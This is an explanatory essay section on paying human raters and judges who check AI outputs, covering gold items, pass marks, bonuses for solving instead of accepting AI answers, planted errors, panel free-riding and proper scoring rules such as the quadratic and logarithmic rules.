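On a 25-item check, easing off from 90% to 84% accuracy sizeably reduces the rater's chance of the bonus. On a 400-item check it reduces that chance by almost nothing, so the rater can safely make less effort. The company can raise the pass mark, but then raters who work at the level it wants will be close to the mark, and some will fail through bad luck. Cautious people want extra pay for that risk, which adds to the company's costs.

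Both papers find that under a two-level bonus, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checked items. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if pay instead rises linearly with measured quality, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the fastest rate any payment rule can achieve. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would then reduce the gap to 25% of its former size, compared with 44% under a two-level bonus. An earlier paper by Frick and colleagues had found that the gap under a two-level bonus shrinks exponentially if workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels instead of adjusting their effort gradually.

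These rates describe what happens as *n* grows, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper for a company that checks 30 items. They also depend on raters understanding the contract well enough to find the best level of effort, which is doubtful when so few say their metrics are clear. Whatever the mathematics, linear pay still has the advantage that every correct gold item is worth the same to every rater, regardless of their score so far.

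The quality of each check matters as much as the number of checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* multiplies the number of checked items, *n*, by the information each one gives about the rater's care. In the example with the 70% preference, each repeated item gives about 65 times as much information as a comparison with an expert.

### Choosing gold items

Gold items need answers that are certain and an ordinary format because they are used to measure effort. If careful people split evenly on an item, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort. Raters may also recognise gold items that differ from the rest and take care only on those. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, since raters can exploit a smaller set.

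To find suitable gold items, the researchers rank pairs of answers by how confident an existing reward model is about which one people would prefer, then take the pairs with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs. They then tried these items, along with items containing an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option", on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. People who got all the reward-model items right were more accurate on the remaining work than people who failed at least one, and this difference was larger than for the instructed items. The result suggests that realistic gold items are better at identifying careful raters, though it doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

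Choosing items this way could also build the reward model's biases into the test. If the model tends to score long answers higher, its most confident predictions will often favour the longer answer, and raters who always choose the longer one will pass. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the list. Those experts should check that the shorter answer is better in about half the pairs, and randomise which answer appears first.

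Gold items for approving and flagging have the same problem. Suppose half of ordinary replies are faulty, both errors are equally bad, and a rater has the same sensitivity as judges A and B in the earlier example (a *d′* of 1.81). The platform removes raters with low gold scores and counts every failed item equally. The table shows the results if the rater uses the threshold that maximises their expected gold score.

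| Gold items | Flags when the chance of a fault reaches | Gold score | Misses per 1,000 ordinary replies | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% acceptable, 10% faulty | 0.9 | 92% | about 310 | about 10 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 82% | about 90 | about 90 |
| 10% acceptable, 90% faulty | 0.1 | 92% | about 10 | about 310 |

When most gold items are acceptable, the rater learns to lean towards approval. The gold score rises from 82% to 92%, but errors on ordinary work also rise, from about 180 to 320 per 1,000. This can happen even if raters don't work out the best threshold, because a platform that removes the lowest scorers will keep those who already approved readily.

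A high accuracy target makes the problem worse. Google's raters at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97% accuracy, according to Fraizer and to a joint account by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Fraizer adds that the company had restricted how many questions content moderators could ask one another. Neither account explains how GlobalLogic measured accuracy. But if a firm drew test items at random from work in which 3% of replies were faulty, a rater could reach 97% by approving everything.

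The remedy is to use equal numbers of acceptable and faulty gold items, spread them randomly through the queue, and report the two error rates separately. When faults are rare in ordinary work, the platform also has to weight the penalties, because a balanced set contains a much higher share of faults than raters normally see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ordinary replies are faulty, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the gold set has 50 items of each kind. Each acceptable gold item then represents 18 ordinary replies, and each faulty one represents two.

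| Failed gold item | Ordinary replies it represents | Cost of each error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reply flagged | 18 | 1 | 18 points |
| Faulty reply approved | 2 | 4 | 8 points |

With penalties of 18 points for a false alarm and 8 for a miss, the rater does best by flagging an ordinary reply when the chance of a fault is at least 0.2, as the organisation wants. Equal penalties would lower that threshold to 0.1, and penalties of 1 point for a false alarm and 4 for a miss would lower it to about 0.03. Raters who see the 18 and 8 point penalties may conclude that false alarms are worse than misses, so the platform should tell them toflag at a 1 in 5 chance of a fault and explain that it weighted the scores to match their ordinary work.

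## Making careful checking worth the effort

Judges can have unequal stakes even under a pay scheme that treats approving and flagging alike, because careful checking takes some people more effort than others. Effort matters most when an AI system has already suggested an answer, since the judge can then accept it with almost no work.

### Equal pay, unequal effort

Suppose two raters, Dina and Emil, check an AI's answers to tax questions. Each earns 6 pence for every correct final answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. Both would be right 90% of the time if they worked out the answers themselves. Dina knows the rules by heart and would need at least 1 penny per answer to make that effort worthwhile. Emil has to look them up and would need at least 3 pence.

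Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived a rule for this choice. Let P(AI) be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and P(H) the chance that the judge would be right without it. On average, accepting is worth

P(AI) × reward − (1 − P(AI)) × penalty,

and solving the item is worth

P(H) × reward − (1 − P(H)) × penalty − effort.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

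P(AI) ≥ P(H) − effort / (reward + penalty).

If solving took no effort, a judge would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as the judge. With a reward of 6 pence and no penalty, effort worth 1 penny lowers the minimum chance of being right that the judge requires of the AI by 0.17, and effort worth 3 pence lowers it by 0.50. Here is what Dina and Emil do when the AI has a 70% chance of being right.

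| Judge | Effort | Accepts if P(AI) is at least | Value of accepting | Value of solving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1p | 0.73 | 4.2p | 4.4p | Solve |
| Emil | 3p | 0.40 | 4.2p | 2.4p | Accept |

Emil's final answers to such questions will be right 70% of the time and Dina's 90%, although they have the same pay and ability. Emil leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected because fixing them isn't worth his while. He doesn't trust the AI too much, since he knows exactly how often it is wrong.

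Small differences in ability can have equally large effects. If Dina were right only 86% of the time, her bar would fall to 0.69 and she would accept the AI's answer too. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove more generally that arbitrarily small differences in how well workers can verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour. An organisation shouldn't assume that a rater who checks everything and one who checks nothing have very different attitudes to the job.

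Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving an item correctly. It adds P(H) × bonus to the value of solving, so it exactly offsets the effort when

bonus = effort / P(H).

Dina would need a bonus of 1.1 pence and Emil one of 3.3 pence for both to accept the AI's answer only if it had at least a 90% chance of being right. Giving them the same reason to check therefore means paying them different bonuses, but Dina could then get a larger one by pretending to find the work hard.

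A simpler remedy is to raise the reward for both. At 60 pence per right answer, Dina's bar is 0.88 and Emil's is 0.85, so the difference in effort hardly matters. But this is expensive. If the organisation can verify only one answer in 20, it must pay £12 for each verified right answer to make the average reward 60 pence.

### Paying people to solve items themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people recruited through Prolific, 60 under each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves on a new screen that didn't show the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten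 on which the two did about equally well.

All three schemes paid at most £1.80 on top of a flat £1. The targeted bonus applied only to the 15 images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving correctly | None | 3p | 6p on 15 images |
| Share of AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
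| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where they do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but people who chose to solve an image didn't always do so. Under the fixed bonus, they chose "solve" and then entered the AI's answer at an average rate of 45.4%, compared with 31.8% under the targeted bonus and 17.3% without one. Some of these matches were honest agreement. People without a bonus had no reason to open the second screen when they agreed with the AI, so the gap between 17.3% and 45.4% overstates the copying. But some participants admitted to copying. One wrote that even when the AI was right, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive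 the bonus".

This happens because the formula's bonus is meant to repay the effort of solving, but people earn the same bonus by copying an answer in a few seconds. The fixed bonus was also too generous. Holstein and colleagues had assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds. At that speed, a person would earn about 45 pence either by solving as many images as possible or by accepting every answer. But people under the fixed bonus chose to solve 87% of images and spent no more than about 11 seconds on each.

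The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where the AI was weak. People accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. But they reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 right answers per person under the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 under the fixed one. The targeted bonus therefore suits an organisation that needs to avoid errors better than one that wants as many right answers as possible.

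The gains in accuracy are also less certain than Holstein and colleagues report. Their test statistic for overall accuracy implies more than 6,000 independent observations per group, but each group had only 60 people, who made about 1,500 decisions in total. The analysis seems to have treated statistical weights as extra observations. A recalculation from the reported effect sizes, using 60 people per group, still shows a clear fall in reliance, but neither the 1-point gain in overall accuracy nor the 7-point gain on images where people do better is statistically significant.

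### Bonuses that hardly changed accuracy

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a bonus on a task closer to real rating work, in which people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. Raters earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

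On the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, the same raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. They hadn't seen the AI's verdicts, so the gain can't have come from deferring to the AI less. These sentences were harder for people too, and the bonus may have encouraged more care with them. But the p-value was 0.049 and this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs repeating. For other raters, who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, the bonus slowed them down but did not make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

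Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that had answered three of the four correctly. All of them were eligible for a £6 bonus on top of £18.16, but the researchers told only some of them about it. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the model's answer. Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

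These results conflict less than they seem to. The large effect in the image experiment was on which button people pressed, and anyone can change that at will. The effect on overall accuracy in that experiment was 1 point, compared with 1.6 points for Google DeepMind's bonus and 1.9 for the £3 bonus that Laux and colleagues offered people judging building entrances. All three accuracy effects are small, and a rater who doesn't know how to find the answer can't improve much by trying harder.

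The bonuses also differed in how much a single careful answer was worth. The image experiment paid for each answer separately, while Google DeepMind's bonus depended on a pass mark of 80%, which many raters were unlikely to reach. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing on six ratings, but about an 11% chance on 14, roughly the number that raters completed in an hour. That rater could improve their chances by doing fewer ratings.

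In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the £6 bonus depended only indirectly on whether participants answered correctly. They would earn it if another AI, imitating the way they had questioned the model, improved its score on 72 similar questions by at least 10 percentage points. No one succeeded, though one participant's conversations raised the score from 75% to 84.9%. Participants could in principle win the bonus by questioning the model cleverly even if they then accepted a wrong answer, and they probably wouldn't win it by finding the right answer through outside knowledge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an organisation pays judges for being right.

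Differences like these are common because researchers rarely design bonuses systematically. Kaur and colleagues found that in most studies of people working with AI, the researchers did not explain how they had set the basic pay.

An organisation can also help judges get more from their effort. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's web searches and quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters took longer but weren't misled when the AI was wrong. In a later round, raters with more practice reached 74.1% without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Both gains were several times larger than the gain from the bonus.

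### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, the reward needed to make checking worthwhile rises as AI makes fewer errors. Suppose a judge who checks an answer always finds any error, and checking takes effort worth 3 pence. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the judge's chance of being right by 10 percentage points, so the reward for a right answer has to be at least 30 pence. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the reward has to be at least £3.

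| AI's error rate | Reward per right answer | Paid per 1,000 items | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.30 | £300 | 100 | £3 |
| 1% | £3 | £3,000 | 10 | £300 |
| 0.1% | £30 | £30,000 | 1 | £30,000 |

The effort of checking 1,000 items is worth only £30 in every row. The rest of the money is there to stop judges from collecting the reward without checking.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion that an organisation may rationally delay better AI, use it without human checks, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, in which an organisation has a reason to invest less in the reliability of its AI if it wants effort from a person.

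There is some evidence that people behave this way. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, described in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

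The figures in the table are for judges who care only about money and whom the organisation can't fine. At an error rate of 1%, a £3 fine for each missed error would give judges the same incentive as a £3 reward, and the organisation would then need to pay only 3 pence per item for the effort. But few raters would accept fines a hundred times their pay per item, especially as even careful people miss some errors. Salaried professionals may need less encouragement, because they may fear for their jobs or take pride in their work. However, Wharton's summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

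Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem is general. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, even in schemes that check only a random sample of answers, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. For more complicated schemes, such as pass marks or bonuses for agreeing with other raters, the cost must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, but possibly much more slowly. For judges who are indifferent to risk, this second bound grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. When errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, the first bound rises a hundredfold and the second only threefold. A well-designed pass mark may therefore cost much less than the table suggests, although the proof doesn't show how to design one.

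Costs also fall if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI makes the same ten errors per 1,000 items, but all among 50 items it marks as uncertain. Its error rate on those items is 20%, so a reward of 15 pence per right answer is enough to make checking worthwhile. Paying for 50 right answers costs £7.50, instead of the £3,000 needed when the errors could be anywhere.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of division. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people took over the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about, with several raters voting on each, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when those raters could also see the AI's quotations. The approach depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong, because people don't review the sentences it is confident about and so can't catch its errors there.

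### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation deliberately show the judge a wrong AI answer on a small share of items and pay a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of items contain a planted error and checking an item takes effort worth 3 pence, a bonus of 60 pence makes checking worthwhile, because 5% of 60 pence is 3 pence. Over 1,000 items, the bonuses cost £30, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The organisation also has to pay for preparing the planted errors.

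The scheme works only if judges can't recognise a planted error without checking the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering good AI answers or reusing real AI errors that people have corrected. Real errors look more natural, but a good AI produces few of them, so an organisation may need both kinds. The organisation also has to keep the planted answers out of its products and training data.

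In Yin and colleagues' model, a judge may miss an error but never makes a mistake on a correct answer. Real judges can do both, so the organisation still needs the balanced, weighted set of gold items described earlier. Using such a set achieves most of what Yin and colleagues recommend.

Yin and colleagues report that their method cost about 80% less than rival methods to estimate opinions from survey data with the same precision, and about 70% less on a set of protein data. But they simulated the raters, who responded to the bonus exactly as the theory assumes, and it is an open question whether real people would do so.

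### One reward for the whole panel

A common reward gives judges no monetary reason to slant their reports, but it gives them only a weak reason to check carefully. In the earlier panel of 11, each judge who checks the output is right two times in three. A judge who doesn't check can only guess, and is right half the time. For simplicity, the majority decides and both errors are equally bad.

One judge's vote decides the outcome only when the other ten split five to five. If all ten have checked, the chance of that is

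252 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 13.7%,

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five judges from ten. Checking raises the judge's own accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, from 50% to 66.7%. But it raises the panel's accuracy, and so the chance of a shared bonus, by only 13.7% of that, or 2.3 points.

If checking takes effort worth €0.10, a bonus for the judge's own right answer has to be at least €0.60 to make checking worthwhile. A shared bonus has to be at least €4.39 for each judge. Given how often the judges would earn each bonus, the organisation would pay about €42 per output under the shared bonus and €4.40 under the individual one.

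The chance that one vote is decisive also depends on the voting rule. If half of outputs are faulty, the chance is 14.2% under the seven-approval rule, about the same as under majority rule. It is only 0.9% if approval has to be unanimous, because a judge's vote is then decisive only when all ten colleagues approve. Judges under a unanimity rule therefore have even less reason to check carefully.

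*Group Wisdom at a Price* (Michelini, Haret and Grossi) models judges who can either make the effort and vote, or abstain. The table applies this model to the 11 judges. The last column shows the smallest shared bonus that gives every judge who is checking a reason to continue.

| Judges who check and vote | Panel's accuracy | Gain from the last judge's check | Shared bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
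| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points | €0.60 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 7.4 points | €1.35 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 4.9 points | €2.03 |
| 7 | 82.7% | 3.7 points | €2.73 |
| 9 | 85.5% | 2.8 points | €3.52 |
| 11 | 87.8% | 2.3 points | €4.39 |

With a shared bonus of €2, no more than three judges will check. Hiring more judges won't help, since they will also leave the checking to others. Even a bonus of €5 doesn't guarantee that all 11 will check. If only one judge is checking, a second gains nothing by joining, because two votes can only agree or tie. One judge checking while ten abstain is therefore an equilibrium at any bonus above €0.60. Judges who can coordinate may do better, for example by agreeing in advance who will check which outputs.

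Abstaining is much less harmful than guessing. If three judges check and the other eight abstain, the panel is right 74% of the time. If the other eight have to vote and do so by tossing a coin, the panel is right only 62% of the time, less often than a single judge who checks. A panel with a common reward should therefore let its members abstain.

Unequal stakes make the problem worse. Suppose a wrong decision would also hurt the reputations of three of the 11 judges, so that a right one is worth €5 to them but only €1 to the other eight. In Michelini and colleagues' model, at most three judges will then check, and if three do, it will be those three. The organisation would be paying 11 judges for the accuracy of a panel of three at best.

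*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) explains the general problem. When a team divides everything it produces among its members, and nobody can observe how hard each one works, no way of dividing it gives all of them enough reason to work. In the 11-judge panel, the last judge's check is worth making if a right decision is worth at least €4.39 in total. But if the judges split that value equally, each will check only when a right decision is worth more than about €48.

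Under Holmström's remedy, an outside party pays every team member a large bonus if the team reaches a target, and keeps the money if it doesn't. Suppose the panel's 11 judges assess 400 outputs with known answers, and each gets a bonus if the majority is right on at least 346. If all 11 check every output, they reach the target about 81% of the time. If one of them guesses throughout, the chance falls to about 31%. A bonus of about €100 per judge is then enough to justify the €40 worth of effort each puts into checking. Paying a shared bonus for each right decision instead would cost about €1,540 per judge.

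This works only if the judges trust one another to check. If three of them guess throughout, the panel has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the target, even if the other eight check everything. Those eight then have no reason to keep checking. The target also has to match the difficulty of the outputs, because the panel will ignore a target that is too hard and can relax if it is too easy.

### How large a panel should be

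*A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) shows that organisations don't always need to choose the size of a panel very carefully, even when members may free ride. In its model, committee members want the same outcome, decide separately whether to pay for evidence, and then pool what they find. There is a best committee size, beyond which members begin to leave the work to others. But any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, still does better than one with two members fewer than the best size. If the best size were nine, a committee of 30 would do better than a committee of seven.

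The result holds only if the value of each extra piece of evidence falls quickly and steadily. Koriyama and Szentes show that this can happen when evidence varies in strength, but not when it only points one way or the other. In the 11-judge panel, where evidence only points one way or the other, a second piece adds nothing to the first, but a third can break a tie.

An organisation that is unsure how many judges it needs can therefore choose a larger panel if the judges report how strong their evidence is and pool it before deciding. If the judges only vote yes or no, paying each one for their own answers to gold items is safer, because checking then raises a judge's chance of the bonus by 16.7 percentage points regardless of panel size.

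## Scoring judges' stated confidence

When the truth about an output can be checked later, an organisation can ask each judge for the probability of a fault, pay everyone by the same proper scoring rule, and apply its own threshold to the reports. If the three pharmacists all report 0.3, the hospital will flag the reply, because its threshold is 0.2. If the hospital later changes its view of how bad each error is, it can change the threshold and apply it to reports it has already collected.

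The organisation has to learn the truth about some outputs, through gold items or a specialist's later review. As with other bonuses, it can check a random sample and pay proportionally more for each checked report.

It also has to combine the reports in a way that accounts for whether the judges relied on the same evidence. If they all did, as the pharmacists did, three reports of 0.3 mean a 0.3 chance of a fault. But suppose 10% of replies are faulty, and each judge independently notices a different warning sign that raises their estimate from 0.1 to 0.3. Given all three signs, the chance of a fault is about 0.86. The average of the reports would still be 0.3, so the form should also ask what each judge noticed.

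### Why honesty pays under a quadratic rule

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on economic experiments, traces the original scoring rule to a 1950 paper by Brier. Let *q* be the probability of a fault that the judge states. With a top payment of €1, this quadratic rule pays

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the output is faulty, and

1 − *q*² if it is acceptable.

A judge who believes the probability is *p* can expect

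*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *q*²].

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms gives

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The judge's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the payment otherwise. The judge therefore earns the most on average by reporting their true belief, whatever that belief is. A report that is 0.1 away from the belief costs the judge 1 cent on average, and one that is 0.3 away costs 9 cents.

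A linear rule, which pays *q* if the output is faulty and 1 − *q* if it is acceptable, encourages judges to overstate their confidence. If a judge believes the output is faulty with probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected payment is (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1). This rises with *q* when *p* is above one half and falls when *p* is below it, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the judge thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

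The logarithmic rule is proper, like the quadratic one. The score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the true outcome, so a report that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0 and all others score less. Here are the average scores for a judge who believes the chance of a fault is 0.3.

| Stated probability | Quadratic rule | Linear rule | Logarithmic rule (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
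| 0 | €0.70 | **€0.70** | Unlimited loss |
| 0.1 | €0.75 | €0.66 | −1.10 |
| 0.3 | **€0.79** | €0.58 | **−0.88** |
| 0.5 | €0.75 | €0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | €0.70 | €0.46 | −1.15 |
| 1 | €0.30 | €0.30 | Unlimited loss |

Under the linear rule, all three pharmacists would do best by reporting 0, and the hospital would approve a reply it wants to flag.

The two proper rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A judge who gives a faulty reply a 1% chance of being faulty scores −6.6 under the logarithmic rule, and one who gives it a 0.1% chance scores −10. Under the quadratic rule, both score close to zero. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so an organisation can't rescale it to fit between a minimum and a maximum payment. To pay judges by it, the organisation has to bar reports very close to 0 or 1.

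The quadratic rule also suits forms that offer only round numbers. Healy cites a proof that quadratic rules are the only proper ones under which a judge always does best by reporting the available number nearest their actual confidence. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge choosing between 10% and 20% should switch to 20% at about 14.5%, not at the midpoint of 15%.

### Rewarding careful checking

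A proper rule pays for knowledge as well as honesty, but the extra pay for knowledge is small when faults are rare. If 10% of replies are faulty, a judge who reads none of them can always report 0.1 and earn €0.91 per reply on average under the quadratic rule. A judge who finds every fault earns €1, so checking adds only 9 cents per reply. With a fault rate of 1%, it adds 1 cent. Scoring probabilities therefore doesn't solve the problem that oversight becomes more expensive as AI improves.

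Paying only for gold items, half of them faulty, raises the value of perfect checking to 25 cents per paid item. But judges who know this will report the chance of a fault among gold items, which is higher than among ordinary ones. If 10% of ordinary items are faulty, the organisation can correct for this by dividing the reported odds by nine, which turns a report of 0.6 into about 0.14. Judges need to know which mix of items to assume, because the correction would be wrong for anyone who had already allowed for the lower fault rate among ordinary items.

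### Small lies near the threshold

Using one scoring rule for all judges gives them the same payments for the same reports, but it doesn't remove their other stakes. Suppose a pharmacist believes that the chance of a fault is 0.15 but wants the hospital to hold the reply, to avoid any risk of an incident review. Reporting 0.21 would put the reply above the hospital's threshold. Under the quadratic rule, this lie lowers the pharmacist's expected payment by 0.06² of the top payment, which is 0.36 cents if the top payment is €1 and 36 cents if it is €100.

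The rule is much better at discouraging large lies than small ones. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.15 would cost a judge about 20 cents with a top payment of €1. So an organisation should still remove the complaints and reviews that give judges a reason to prefer one decision. It can also leave the threshold off the form, since judges don't need it to state a probability.

### A score that includes the judge's time

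Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a logarithmic rule in an experiment on debate, in which two people argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was

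log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate.

A judge who continued twice and ended with 90% on the correct answer scored −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer, the score was −3.42. The deduction for length is the same whatever probability the judge finally states, so it affects only when to stop, not the incentive to be honest. Michael and colleagues included it because they wanted to know what a judge could learn in limited time, and the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story.

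Suppose a judge is 70% sure and expects another round to leave them either 50% or 90% sure, with equal probability. Continuing raises their expected score by about 0.15, which is more than the 0.05 deduction. For a judge who is 95% sure and expects to end at 91% or 99%, again with equal probability, the gain is only about 0.03, so it is better to stop. The deduction for another round is the same for every judge, but the extra reading can still tire some more than others.

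Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the judges had the same scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule improved their accuracy. Their probabilities were fairly accurate overall, but the judges were overconfident when nearly certain. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters couldn't reply to the judge's final reasoning.

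The judges earned an hourly wage, so the score didn't affect their pay. Michael and colleagues asked them to maximise their average score and published the averages on a leaderboard. A leaderboard can create different incentives if people care about their rank.

### Changing the price of a wrong answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, came closer to testing the effect of stakes, because they changed the bonuses partway through. Their 16 judges were the better-performing half of 32 people who had completed a pilot. For each question, the judges had up to five minutes with a passage, some highlighted extracts and two possible answers. On some questions they also read an argument for each answer. They responded on a seven-point slider with "abstain" in the middle.

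| Response | Original bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, very confident | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Right, moderately confident | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Right, slightly confident | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong, very confident | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

Under the original bonuses, a slightly confident answer pays as much on average as abstaining when

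0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.15,

where *p* is the judge's chance of being right. The solution is 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Under the new bonuses, it is 0.37/0.52, or about 71%. Parrish and colleagues give these figures as 60% and 75%, probably because they compared the strategies only at intervals of five percentage points.

The table shows what judges did on their first attempt at each question, before they saw any counter-arguments.

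| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, original bonus | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| No arguments, new bonus | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 4.6 |
| Arguments, original bonus | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 |
| Arguments, new bonus | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 4.5 |

With the new bonuses, abstentions roughly tripled among judges who saw no arguments and almost quadrupled among those who did. But the judges who saw no arguments were hardly more reliable when they did answer. Their right answers fell by 11.5 percentage points and their wrong ones by 3.4, which suggests that about 77% of the answers they withheld would have been right. If they had given those answers with slight confidence, they would have earned about 23 cents for each on average, instead of 20 cents for abstaining.

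With arguments, only about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining was sensible. But the improvement from 3.6 to 4.5 could be chance, since Parrish and colleagues found that the bonuses had no significant effect on accuracy among the questions judges answered.

Money may not explain the rise in abstentions either. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses, they also reminded the judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. The judges had also had more practice by then. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the money, the reminder and the promise. A cleaner test would give half the judges the new bonuses and all of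 them the same message.

### Risk aversion

The proof that honest reporting is a judge's best strategy assumes that judges care only about their average payment, but many people prefer a smaller, safer amount. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that a risk-averse person can remove all the risk from the quadratic rule by reporting the same probability for each outcome. With a top payment of €1, a report of 0.5 always pays €0.75.

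Less extreme caution can also change a decision. Suppose two judges both believe the chance of a fault is 0.15. One cares only about the average payment and reports 0.15. The other values money by its square root, so that €1 is worth only twice as much as €0.25, and does best by reporting about 0.22. The hospital's threshold is 0.2, so it would approve the reply based on the first judge's report and flag it based on the second's. Both judges are offered the same payments in euros, but their stakes differ because the same loss matters more to one of them.

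Healy describes three remedies. The organisation can keep payments small so that risk matters less, but this gives judges less reason to take care. It can measure each judge's attitude to risk and correct the reports, but this takes extra work and may introduce new errors. Or it can pay judges in chances of winning a prize.

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui tested in 2013, uses the last approach. The quadratic formula stays the same, but a score of 0.84 now gives the judge an 84% chance of winning a fixed prize, such as €8, instead of paying 84 cents. The judge wins either €8 or nothing, so there is no smaller, safer prize to prefer. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should therefore report honestly, however they feel about risk.

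Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that people report as if they were indifferent to risk when the quadratic rule pays in lottery chances. But the judge still has to combine two uncertainties, whether the output is faulty and whether the draw will pay out. Healy describes most of the experimental evidence on people's ability to do this as negative, although the results for scoring rules are better.

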